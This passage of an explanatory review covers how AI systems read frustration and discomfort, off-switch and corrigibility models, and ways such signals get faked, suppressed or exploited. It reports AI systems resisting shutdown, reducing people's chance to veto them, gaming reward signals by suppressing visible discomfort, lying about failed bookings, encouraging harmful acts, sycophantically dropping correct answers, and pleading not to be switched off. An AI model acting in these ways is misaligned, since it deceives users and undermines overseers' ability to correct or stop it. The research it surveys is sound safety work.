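The labels record listeners' judgments rather than patients' own reports of how they felt. The researchers also sought out calls likely to contain frustration, so the figures don't measure how common it is. Still, a clinic that screens calls by transcript would treat many frustrated patients as calm. Michael and colleagues recommend that a service never judge a short answer free of frustration from the transcript alone. If the question matters medically, the assistant could follow a bare "no" with a more open question.

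Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, used synthetic speech to produce 353 requests in four versions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They asked eight models that take in sound directly to judge the tone and ignore the words. The models reported frustration in 40–75% of clips where only the wording was frustrated, but in at most 3.1% of clips where only the voice was.

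Ten human listeners who heard excerpts didn't do very well either. They classified the voices correctly 65% of the time and heard frustration in a quarter of the neutral clips. The voices were synthetic and sounded only mildly frustrated, with no real feeling behind them. Seven of the eight models recognised strong acted anger in 73–100% of clips, so they can detect emotion in a voice when it is obvious. In the two models whose internals could be inspected, simple classifiers picked out the frustrated voice at an early stage of processing with 67% and 69% accuracy. Some of the information therefore reaches these models, and better training might teach them to use it.

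Seven of the models answered questions roughly as well when the voice was frustrated as when it wasn't. Luo and colleagues warn that this doesn't show a model can stay steady under pressure if it hasn't noticed the frustration.

### True but unwelcome answers

Someone can be unhappy with an answer because it is wrong, or because it is correct but unwelcome. Suppose the man's lease requires two months' notice and he gave one, so his landlord may keep a month's rent from the deposit. When the assistant points this out, he writes "are you sure?" He might have written the same thing if the assistant had misread the lease.

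Real users seem to object to disagreement more than to error. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared nearly 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the assistant either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Whether the assistant was right made less difference. Users disputed 19.3% of the challenges that a language model judged correct and 23.8% of those it judged incorrect.

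Pushback is therefore weak evidence that a challenge was wrong. Suppose 20% of an assistant's challenges are mistaken, so the odds of a mistake are 0.25. Pushback multiplies those odds by 23.8 ÷ 19.3, or 1.23, which raises the probability to only 24%. When a second model judged correctness on a smaller sample, the ratio was nearly 2, which would raise the probability to about 33%. Either probability is high enough to justify rechecking the lease, but not retracting the challenge.

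Huang also found that one simulated user, played by a GPT model, pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements. It did so mostly when it judged the assistant to be wrong. Some other simulators behaved more like people. A developer who tests an assistant only on simulated users like the first could conclude that complaints are a good guide to errors.

Language models often give in to users when they shouldn't. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a user suggested a wrong answer and asked four small models whether they were sure. The models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers. When given a reference note with real evidence, they corrected 54–64% of their wrong answers. An objection without evidence doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such objections made models drop correct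 answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones.

Training a model to resist pressure can make it stubborn. In one case, Ma and colleagues reduced a model's unjustified retreats by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting itself when given evidence fell by about 50 points. Training for both goals together helped only partly. The conflict may be milder in models that reason before they answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that resisting pressure and accepting correction can vary independently when small models have enough space to finish their reasoning.

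An assistant that receives "are you sure?" should therefore check the claim again without counting the man's displeasure as evidence against it. If it misread the lease, it should say so, explain what has changed and correct the letter. If it read the clause correctly, it should keep the claim and quote the clause. If the clause is unclear, it should say that and suggest a tenants' advice service. His reaction is still a good reason to change how it presents its answer. It could drop a lecture about reading contracts, or suggest asking whether a new tenant has already moved in.

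Some attempts at tact make the answer worse. In an example from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a user doubts that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model tells the user they are right, repeats that the wall fell in 1989 and apologises for the error, which leaves it unclear whether the date was wrong.

Burying the bad news in a long answer is no better. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models corrected a false belief, they did so in two or three lines of an answer that averaged 47 lines. Even after an explicit correction, fewer than half of the ratings by English and German speakers marked the false statement as inaccurate. If the man stays calm after getting the answer about his deposit, he may not have read as far as the bad news.

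The distinction matters even more in training, where missing it can make a model more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. DRIFT would treat the true statement about the lease as a disliked answer and train the model to avoid it. The word-by-word method has a similar weakness because it relies on the model's own reaction to the complaint. Of the four models Ma and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B, which Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained, gave up the smallest share of its correct answers, but that share was still 17%. Developers could reduce the risk by checking disputed facts before training on a complaint and, when the facts were right, using the complaint to adjust only length, format and tone.

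If the man decides he has heard enough about the notice period, the assistant should drop the subject and finish his letter, but it still shouldn't write that the lease entitles him to the whole deposit.

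## Whether inferred discomfort can stand in for a stop command

A robot carrying a tray of tea should obey the word "stop" without deliberating. But a woman sitting in an armchair may never say it, because she is polite or half asleep, or because she expects the tray to miss her. If the robot always stopped when she was uneasy, she might seem not to need the word.

The argument for treating discomfort as a stop command starts from the premise that a person's discomfort is evidence of what she wants. A robot that tries to serve her but is uncertain what she wants will value that evidence, so it will stop when it sees that she is uncomfortable, for the same reason that it would stop if she told it to. Researchers who study corrigibility have given each of these steps some support, but have also found serious problems with each.

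### The off-switch game

Much of the support comes from a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot has one possible action, and a person knows what that action is worth to her, U. The robot tries to maximise value for her but can only roughly estimate U. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

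Suppose she always judges correctly. If she allows the action, it was good for her. If she switches the robot off, the action was bad, and a robot that wants what is best for her loses nothing by stopping. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

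Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U.

A robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if she makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child has poor judgement. They assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow for a fixed error rate, which makes the arithmetic easier.

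Suppose that carrying the tray past the woman is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that she judges wrongly 20% of the time. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for her decision, she allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. The robot should defer to her because waiting has the higher expected value.

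### Looking at her face first

The robot now has a camera and looks for signs of discomfort before it chooses. She shows discomfort in 70% of the cases where the action is bad and 10% of those where it is good. The table assumes that whether her discomfort shows has no bearing on whether she judges correctly when the robot asks.

| | She shows no discomfort | She shows discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 66% | 34% |
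| Probability that the action is good | 82% | 18% |
| Value of acting | 6.36 | −6.47 |
| Value of waiting for her decision | 6.18 | −0.24 |
| Value of switching off | 0 | 0 |

With the camera, the robot stops without a command when the person looks uneasy, as the argument predicts. But it also goes ahead without asking when she looks calm, because the camera has removed its reason to wait.

With equal stakes on both sides, this robot waits only if its confidence that the action is good lies between 20% and 80%. Seeing her calm face raises that confidence from 60% to 82%. Because she is right only 80% of the time, the robot calculates that letting her decide would now give a slightly worse result. On average, the camera raises the value she gets from 4 to 4.2. But the robot now carries out a bad action on 12% of all occasions, up from 8%, and she no longer has a say in any of these decisions.

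Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model assumes that a person's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They acknowledge that if there are other sources, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from one of them and then decide for itself. The assumption fails here because discomfort is another source, which the robot can observe without disabling the switch.

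The independence assumption matters too. If all her mistakes about bad actions happen when she shows no discomfort, because she hasn't noticed the tray, then waiting is worth only 5.33 when she looks calm, and the robot has even more reason to go ahead. If she instead hides her unease out of politeness but always objects to a bad action when asked, waiting is worth 6.55 and the robot should keep asking. A designer can't tell which case applies from the detector's accuracy alone.

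### Whether discomfort shows what she wants

In the off-switch game, the human's decision whether to switch the robot off is informative because it depends on what the robot's action is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which can also switch a robot off but gives it no information about its plan. A flinch caused by the tray resembles her decision, while one caused by a loud noise on television is closer to the lightning strike.

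To tell whether a person's discomfort means she wants it to stop, a robot needs a model of how her behaviour depends on her wishes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) analyses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. It concludes that the inference is highly sensitive to many plausible errors in the model of behaviour, and that no realistic model will be free of them. The analysis doesn't cover reflexes such as a flinch, which are probably even harder to model.

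Some of these errors predictably make a robot more or less obedient. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a robot that received orders from an imperfect person and tried to infer her preferences from them. When the robot's model left out things she cared about, it obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant things as well, the robot obeyed more and still did better than the one that followed every order. Suppose the woman dislikes the hum of the tea robot's motor, but its model covers only distance and speed. The model can't explain why she leans away from a slow robot two metres off, so the robot may dismiss the lean as noise.

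Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features in a robot's model of human preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and calculates how often a preference estimate based on each order alone would have led it to obey. If the estimates would not nearly always have led it to obey, its model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. A home robot could do something similar with discomfort. For the first few weeks, it would stop at every sign of discomfort and ask what was wrong. If its own explanations seldom matched the person's answers, it would keep stopping and asking.

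### When the uncertainty runs out

A robot that obeys only because it is uncertain may stop obeying as it learns. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, obedience fell over time until the robot followed an order only when the order was the best one. If the robot's model is correct, this benefits an owner who makes mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other critics call the underlying difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything it can about its owner's wishes, her "stop" gives it no new information, so it no longer has a reason to stop. Watching for discomfort could make this happen sooner, because a camera collects far more observations in an evening than she gives commands.

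A robot that really knows what a person wants may need no correction. But a robot with a wrong model of what the person wants can become just as certain, and neither robot can tell from its own certainty whether its model is right.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a game closer to the robot with the camera. The person first sends the robot information about her preferences. The robot learns from it and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is still uncertain after learning. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 imperfect statements of preference, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. This is a reason for a discomfort detector to output a realistic probability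 instead of just a verdict of "comfortable".

Benavoli and colleagues show that when communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will never defer, even to someone who is always right. A penalty can also stop an uncertain robot from deferring. If the woman in the example judged wrongly only 10% of the time, then when she looked calm, waiting would be worth 7.18 and acting 6.36, so the robot would still ask. But if the annoyance of each question reduced the value of waiting by more than about 0.82, the robot would stop asking and rely on her face, which it can read without disturbing her.

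Benavoli and colleagues also find that the person has no incentive to deceive a robot that shares her goal. This result is about messages people choose to send, so it offers little assurance about involuntary signals such as a wince.

A robot may have reason to value interruption even when it is certain of its goal. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that such an agent can still expect people to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal. The robot may know that the woman doesn't want a tray near her face and still need to hear "stop" because its depth camera has misjudged the distance.

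### When the robot's values are wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it isn't. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus should be. With that error, the robot values the risky option at either 2 or 54, so it takes that option whatever the person says. The person then loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than they can gain from all the other cases.

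An off switch doesn't help if the robot treats the instruction to shut down as evidence. That evidence can only change the robot's belief about whether the risky option is worth 2 or 54, and it prefers that option either way. When Carey instead hard-codes the robot to shut down on instruction, the person can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The person's average result is then 0.9.

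A discomfort detector can itself have a sign error. Suppose the tea robot has learned to read a tight, frustrated smile as pleasure. As the woman becomes more uneasy, she smiles more, and the robot becomes more confident that it should come closer. A hard-coded "stop" command would still halt it.

A hard-coded off switch can also fail, because a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey tries to fix this by rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot will try to get itself shut down. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would otherwise have gained, a trivial advantage or disadvantage decides whether it avoids the switch. The designer therefore has to ensure that the command works wherever the robot is and whichever route it takes.

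Any method fails if someone programs it wrongly, as a defender of CIRL could point out, but Carey's answer is that methods differ in how much has to be right. A hard-coded stop depends on one small module that engineers can check, while learning values safely depends on the robot's whole set of prior beliefs and its reward function. A discomfort detector trained on thousands of faces is much more like value learning in this respect.

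### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In the main example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether it suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system she has. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

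| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst outcome with old code is −1. Not asking about old code is part of what makes the assistant's question useful, because the user then knows that a question means new code.

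Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant observes everything the person observes, or if she can communicate everything she observes, there is an optimal policy in which the assistant never defers to her. An assistant that could tell from her face everything she knew and felt about the task would come close to this extreme case. In their model, then, an assistant may need to ask less as it gets better at reading her discomfort.

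Deference doesn't rise steadily toward that extreme. In a variant with three operating systems, giving the user more precise information raised the average result from 1 to 1.33 but made the assistant ask less often. Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less. So a designer can't assume that a new sensor, or a clearer display for the user, will make a robot more deferential, even when it makes the pair more successful.

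Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that bypasses someone for her own benefit may still be a concern, because the payoffs in such a model may leave out part of what she cares about. The woman may want to decide where the tea goes even if the robot would choose the same table.

### Other routes to corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2017), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it be correctable. When she presses the off button, he argues, it should turn off because that is what she prefers, "not because it has received new evidence." Even a rough model of her is enough for the agent to predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the button and don't want it to lie to them.

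Christiano also expects such an agent to improve. Even if it has a somewhat distorted idea of its overseer's wishes, it can tell that she would want the distortion fixed, so it helps her fix it. He calls this a broad "basin of attraction". He contrasts such an agent with those that accept correction only as a means to an end, which could become their overseer's adversaries if their values differed even slightly from hers.

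This gives stronger support to commands than to discomfort. A robot needs to know very little about the woman to predict that she wants "stop" to work, but much more to know what she wants when she leans back. But a rough model of her should also be enough to predict that she wouldn't want the robot to treat a calm face as permission. Christiano concedes that corrigibility learned in training can fail in unfamiliar situations, so a robot that has learned to respect her objections at home may not respect them in a hospital.

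Another proposal, corrigibility as a singular target, would give an agent only one goal, to help people correct it. Such a robot would pay attention to the woman's lean because it might reveal a flaw in the robot that she would want to fix. It would tell her what it had noticed and ask about it. If she said "stop", it would obey without working out whether stopping was good for her, since disobeying would reduce her power to correct it. It wouldn't try to eliminate her discomfort, because that isn't its goal. This fits the tea robot well, but it moves the difficulty to training a machine to have this goal and no other.

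Clark's paper helps explain why giving the robot a kind goal isn't enough. Clark argues that if an agent regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human intervention, the chance of being overridden lowers the value it can expect, whatever the goal is. Suppose a task is worth 100 to the robot, and there is a 10% chance of an interruption that would reduce that value by 50. The robot expects 95. If it could lower the chance to 2%, it would expect 99. Clark argues that a goal of human welfare rules out harming people in general, but doesn't necessarily rule out making them less likely to use their veto. A robot with the settled goal of keeping the woman comfortable could use her expressions to tell when she was about to say "stop" and distract her. The argument doesn't apply to agents that are genuinely uncertain of their goals, or that expect people to catch their mistakes.

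A designer can also widen what counts as a command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replaces the usual shutdown button with a more general "shutdown request", which people can make in other ways, and lets the required behaviour depend on the circumstances. Leaning back isn't ordinarily a request, because the woman doesn't mean it as one. But she and the robot's installer could agree that leaning back while the tray is within half a metre of her counts as "stop". The robot could then follow that rule without estimating her feelings.

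### Who interprets the signal

The off-switch game treats both a command and a sign of discomfort as evidence about whether an action is bad. In the earlier example, the woman opposes a bad action 80% of the time and a good one 20% of the time, so her "stop" is four times as likely when the action is bad as when it is good. Her discomfort is seven times as likely, so a robot that treated both purely as evidence would give her discomfort more weight than her command.

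Suppose she says "stop" while looking perfectly calm. The odds that the action is good start at 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Her calm face multiplies them by 3 (0.9 ÷ 0.3) and her "stop" divides them by 4, leaving odds of 1.125, or a probability of 53%. Going ahead is then worth about 0.6 and stopping is worth 0, so if the robot still had a choice at that point, it would carry the tray past her despite her command.

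A command should prevent this calculation. It still needs interpretation, since a microphone can mishear a word or pick it up from the television. Milli and colleagues add that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. But these are questions about whether someone entitled to give the command has given it. Engineers can test how well the system answers them by using recordings, and the woman can test it by saying "stop" and watching what happens.

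When a person leans away from a robot, the robot has to judge whether she dislikes what it is doing enough to want it to stop. It makes that judgement with its model of her, which may be what needs correcting. If it has wrongly learned that she likes it to come close, it will tend to interpret her leaning away as making room for it. A stop command works even if the model is wrong, because the robot doesn't have to infer what she wants.

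Designers can narrow this difference by separating the detector from the rest of the robot. The detector would have a fixed threshold that the planning software couldn't change, and an alarm would halt the robot regardless of the planner's output. The software that plans the tea delivery would then no longer interpret the woman's reactions. The detector would still interpret them, though, and real detectors have mostly done much worse than the one in the example when tested on people who weren't in their training data.

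There is a serious case for having the robot act on whichever evidence is better. Milli and colleagues prove that when people make mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better than one that obeys every order. But they conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, because their models will contain errors. Obeying a mistaken stop command usually does little harm, since the woman can tell the robot to carry on a moment later, while the spilled tea is harder to undo.

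### A one-way rule

A designer can keep much of the benefit of reading discomfort without weakening commands by applying a one-way rule. The robot may stop when it infers discomfort, but it may never cancel a stop because it infers none. It also can't skip a question it would otherwise have asked, or restart after being told to stop, just because the person looks calm. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly recommends that agents that infer a person's condition remain uncertain about it and preserve the person's ability to correct, redirect or stop them.

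The table applies the rule to the earlier example. The percentages are shares of all occasions.

| Policy | Average value | Good action carried out | Bad action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask, ignore discomfort | 4.00 | 48% | 8% |
| Stop at discomfort, otherwise act | 4.20 | 54% | 12% |
| Stop at discomfort, otherwise ask (one-way rule) | 4.08 | 43% | 2% |

The one-way rule does 0.12 worse than letting the robot use discomfort freely, but it cuts bad actions by four-fifths and does slightly better than ignoring discomfort. It also lets fewer good actions go ahead. With a less accurate detector, the needless stops could easily outweigh the gain, unless weak signs only slowed the robot down.

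The rule needs some additions before anyone could implement it, including a way for people to overrule an inferred stop. If the man with the injured knee grimaces, the robot may pause, but if he says "carry on", it should continue unless that would injure him. If he couldn't overrule the pause, the robot's guess about his feelings would override his instruction, which is what the rule is meant to prevent.

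A robot can also learn to treat calm as permission, because a few quiet evenings can make it almost certain that its owner doesn't mind what it does. If it asks only when it is unsure, it will then stop asking, even if it ignores her expression the next evening. It is safer for the designer to fix in advance which actions need permission and let only an explicit instruction shorten the list. The robot can still believe that she is content, as long as this doesn't change what it has to ask. The questions will annoy some owners, but they can tell the robot to stop asking.

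Under this rule, detecting a sign of discomfort can prevent the robot from completing a delivery but can never help it complete one. If its training rewards deliveries, the robot has an incentive to avoid detecting such signs or to suppress them.

If the rule nearly always makes the robot stop before the woman has to speak, she may also get out of the habit of telling it to stop, and nobody will notice if the microphone fails. She could guard against both problems by saying "stop" once a month when nothing is wrong, as people test smoke alarms.

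## How the signal can be faked, suppressed or exploited

If a robot stops whenever it detects discomfort, its user may feign or hide unease, and the robot may learn to reduce the signs of discomfort without addressing the cause. The company that runs the robot may also use accurate readings against the user, and a better detector would make that easier.

### People who feign or hide discomfort

Anyone who finds out that a wince stops a robot can wince on purpose. In the woman's home this hardly matters, because she is entitled to stop the robot anyway. In a hospital corridor, a bored teenager could delay a medicine delivery by grimacing every time the robot set off. People do play this kind of game with robots in public places. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that 21 people stole cookies from a Nao robot, and eight repeatedly pressed its power button. When the robot told people not to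 touch it or take its cookies, most were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters stepped in.

Faked reactions do more damage when a system learns from them. Ten fake grimaces in a corridor might delay a robot by a minute, but if it learns from them, it could avoid that corridor for months. A designer could let strangers' reactions pause the robot briefly, but accept lasting changes only from someone with authority over its task. Trying to detect fakes is riskier, because the robot would also dismiss some real winces.

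People also have good reasons to hide discomfort. A warehouse worker may keep a straight face if his supervisor can see the robot's stress readings. The man with the injured knee may suppress a grimace because he wants to finish his exercise. Such hiding is more deliberate than ordinary politeness and probably becomes more common once people know what the detector is for. A detector tested on volunteers with nothing to lose may therefore have lower recall at work than its published figure. The one-way rule limits the harm, since the robot can't treat a calm face as permission for anything, but the worker still loses the protection of an early stop.

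### Why training can reward suppression

Suppose the tea robot makes the woman uncomfortable ten times an hour. She shows it 60% of the time, and the detector catches 80% of the discomfort she shows. For simplicity, the detector raises no false alarms, so it records 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8 events an hour. During training, the robot loses a point for each recorded event.

If the robot behaves better and causes only five events, the detector records 5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.4. If the robot still causes ten but gets her to show only 30% of them, the detector also records 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The training signal is the same in both cases, although suppression leaves her uncomfortable twice as often.

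Training may even favour suppression. Suppose each delivery earns a point and the robot makes six an hour, so its initial score is 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 points. Moving more gently leaves time for only five deliveries, which gives 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 points. Getting her to hide her discomfort takes no extra time, which gives 6 − 2.4 = 3.6. A program that learns by trial and error would keep doing this if it happened to discover it, without planning to deceive her.

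The robot could discover this in several ways. If it pays her a compliment just as the tray passes her face, she may smile through her discomfort. If it sounds hurt when she leans away, she may sit still next time. It could also approach from an angle where its camera can't see her, since reducing the share of discomfort the detector catches from 80% to 40% also gives 2.4. Approaching from behind might cause more discomfort while the robot records less, as two of the Hertfordshire volunteers showed no visible unease when the robot was behind them.

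Soothing talk sometimes relieves discomfort rather than just suppressing the signs of it. If a woman is tense because she can't tell where a robot is taking a tray, "I'm putting this on the side table" removes the cause. A developer can't tell from the robot's words or her face whether her discomfort was relieved or only hidden, and has to find out whether she felt any better.

### Chatbots that learn to win approval

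The best evidence that training can go wrong in this way comes from text models, usually ones rewarded for approval rather than penalized for discomfort. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a live test at Meta, where researchers trained a chatbot partly to earn heart emojis. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the original, an increase from 0.1% of answers to about 0.13%.

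A chatbot trained to get heart reactions learned to imitate the end of a conversation, because people tend to send hearts when a good conversation ends. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. After training, the share of the chatbot's answers containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Ending a conversation early also prevents the user's next message, where a complaint would appear.

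Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced much worse behaviour in simulation. They repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and it learned to encourage them because they gave it good ratings for agreeing.

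When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the therapy chatbot learned to give harmful advice to them and suitable advice to nearly everyone else. It identified the 2% from background information about each user, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible. An average over all users would barely show the problem, since 2% is only one resident in a care home of 50.

The attempted remedies were unreliable. Making safety examples as much as 75% of the training data did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful advice, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Discarding training conversations that a second model judged harmful stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then steered people away from booking, which is harder to notice. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward manipulation, so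 their results show that chatbots can learn to exploit such users but don't measure how common those users are.

In a milder case with real users, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

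OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a model update to several changes that had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such trials also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of signal it had used in training.

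Approval is an especially poor guide when people don't know that anything has gone wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when people appeared to have acted against their own values, and often regretted it, for example after sending a message that Claude had written. But it stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs. This suggests that a system can harm people without producing any sign of dissatisfaction. It doesn't prove that people prefer being misled, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer.

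### Pleasing the grader

A model may also learn to do whatever its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. This is hard to detect because the model behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026 by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test for it. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a coding task.

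| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version depended much more on its estimate of the grader's preferences. Similarly, a robot that keeps the woman comfortable and one that keeps its detector from registering discomfort would behave the same way until the camera failed or she turned her head away.

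These results all come from text models and mostly involve deliberate ratings, whereas a flinch is hard to control, so they don't show that a robot trained on people's flinches would learn to suppress them. But the arithmetic of the tea example applies to any robot whose reward depends on what its sensors record. The skill with words would also carry over to a robot that spoke through a language model. A robot in a single home would see far fewer reactions than a popular chatbot does, so it might take longer to find these tricks, unless its maker pooled data from many homes or trained it on simulated people. But unlike a chatbot, a robot can also change what its sensors record by choosing where to stand.

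### Robots that object to being switched off

Social pressure can weaken explicit commands as well as involuntary signs, and here the evidence does come from robots. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with a Nao robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

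Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Some said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, while others were surprised, curious or afraid of doing something wrong. Those who switched it off took an average of 10 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. A robot moving at 0.4 metres per second would cover about two metres in the extra time, although people would presumably hurry if it were coming towards them.

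Whether the robot had chatted about itself or stuck to the task made no significant difference to how many people left it on. People hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had stuck to the task suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of it.

This experiment doesn't show that people would leave a dangerous robot running, because nothing was at stake and switching the robot off was optional. The passers-by who kept pressing Nao's power button show that a protest can also have the opposite effect. *It was Tragic* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. If the same is true at home, the owners who like their robots most would be the easiest to talk out of stopping them. A robot should be able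 to warn the woman that it is holding a hot cup above her lap, but it shouldn't plead with her or say it is afraid.

An expressive manner does not fully protect a robot from losing people's trust when it makes mistakes. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to a robot's errors. Fifty men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with one group, and said the same things without moving to the other. After two sessions without errors, it began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and give illogical advice. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that the errors cut the robot's influence over people's decisions by more than half. Reported trust fell sharply for both versions.

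*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that the expressive robot's errors produced more activity in brain regions that people use to think about other minds. During those errors, men with higher levels of the hormone oxytocin also trusted the robot less. The paper notes that oxytocin, popularly known as the "love hormone", was tracking suspicion here. A company that treated a rise in oxytocin as a sign of attachment would have been wrong.

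A friendly manner probably won't protect a robot that makes obvious mistakes, and may make those mistakes more damaging. It could still help conceal discomfort that the person hardly notices, but the experiment didn't test this. It measured whether the men took the robot's advice, not whether they hid their unease or stopped the robot. The evidence about oxytocin is also tentative, because further checks, including one that varied the order of the sessions, supported it only weakly.

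### Operators who use the reading against the person

A detector that triggers a robot to stop can also alert its operator when someone is about to leave. Companies that earn money from people's attention have a reason to act on that. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o hold short conversations with the apps, said goodbye 200 times on each and judged the replies.

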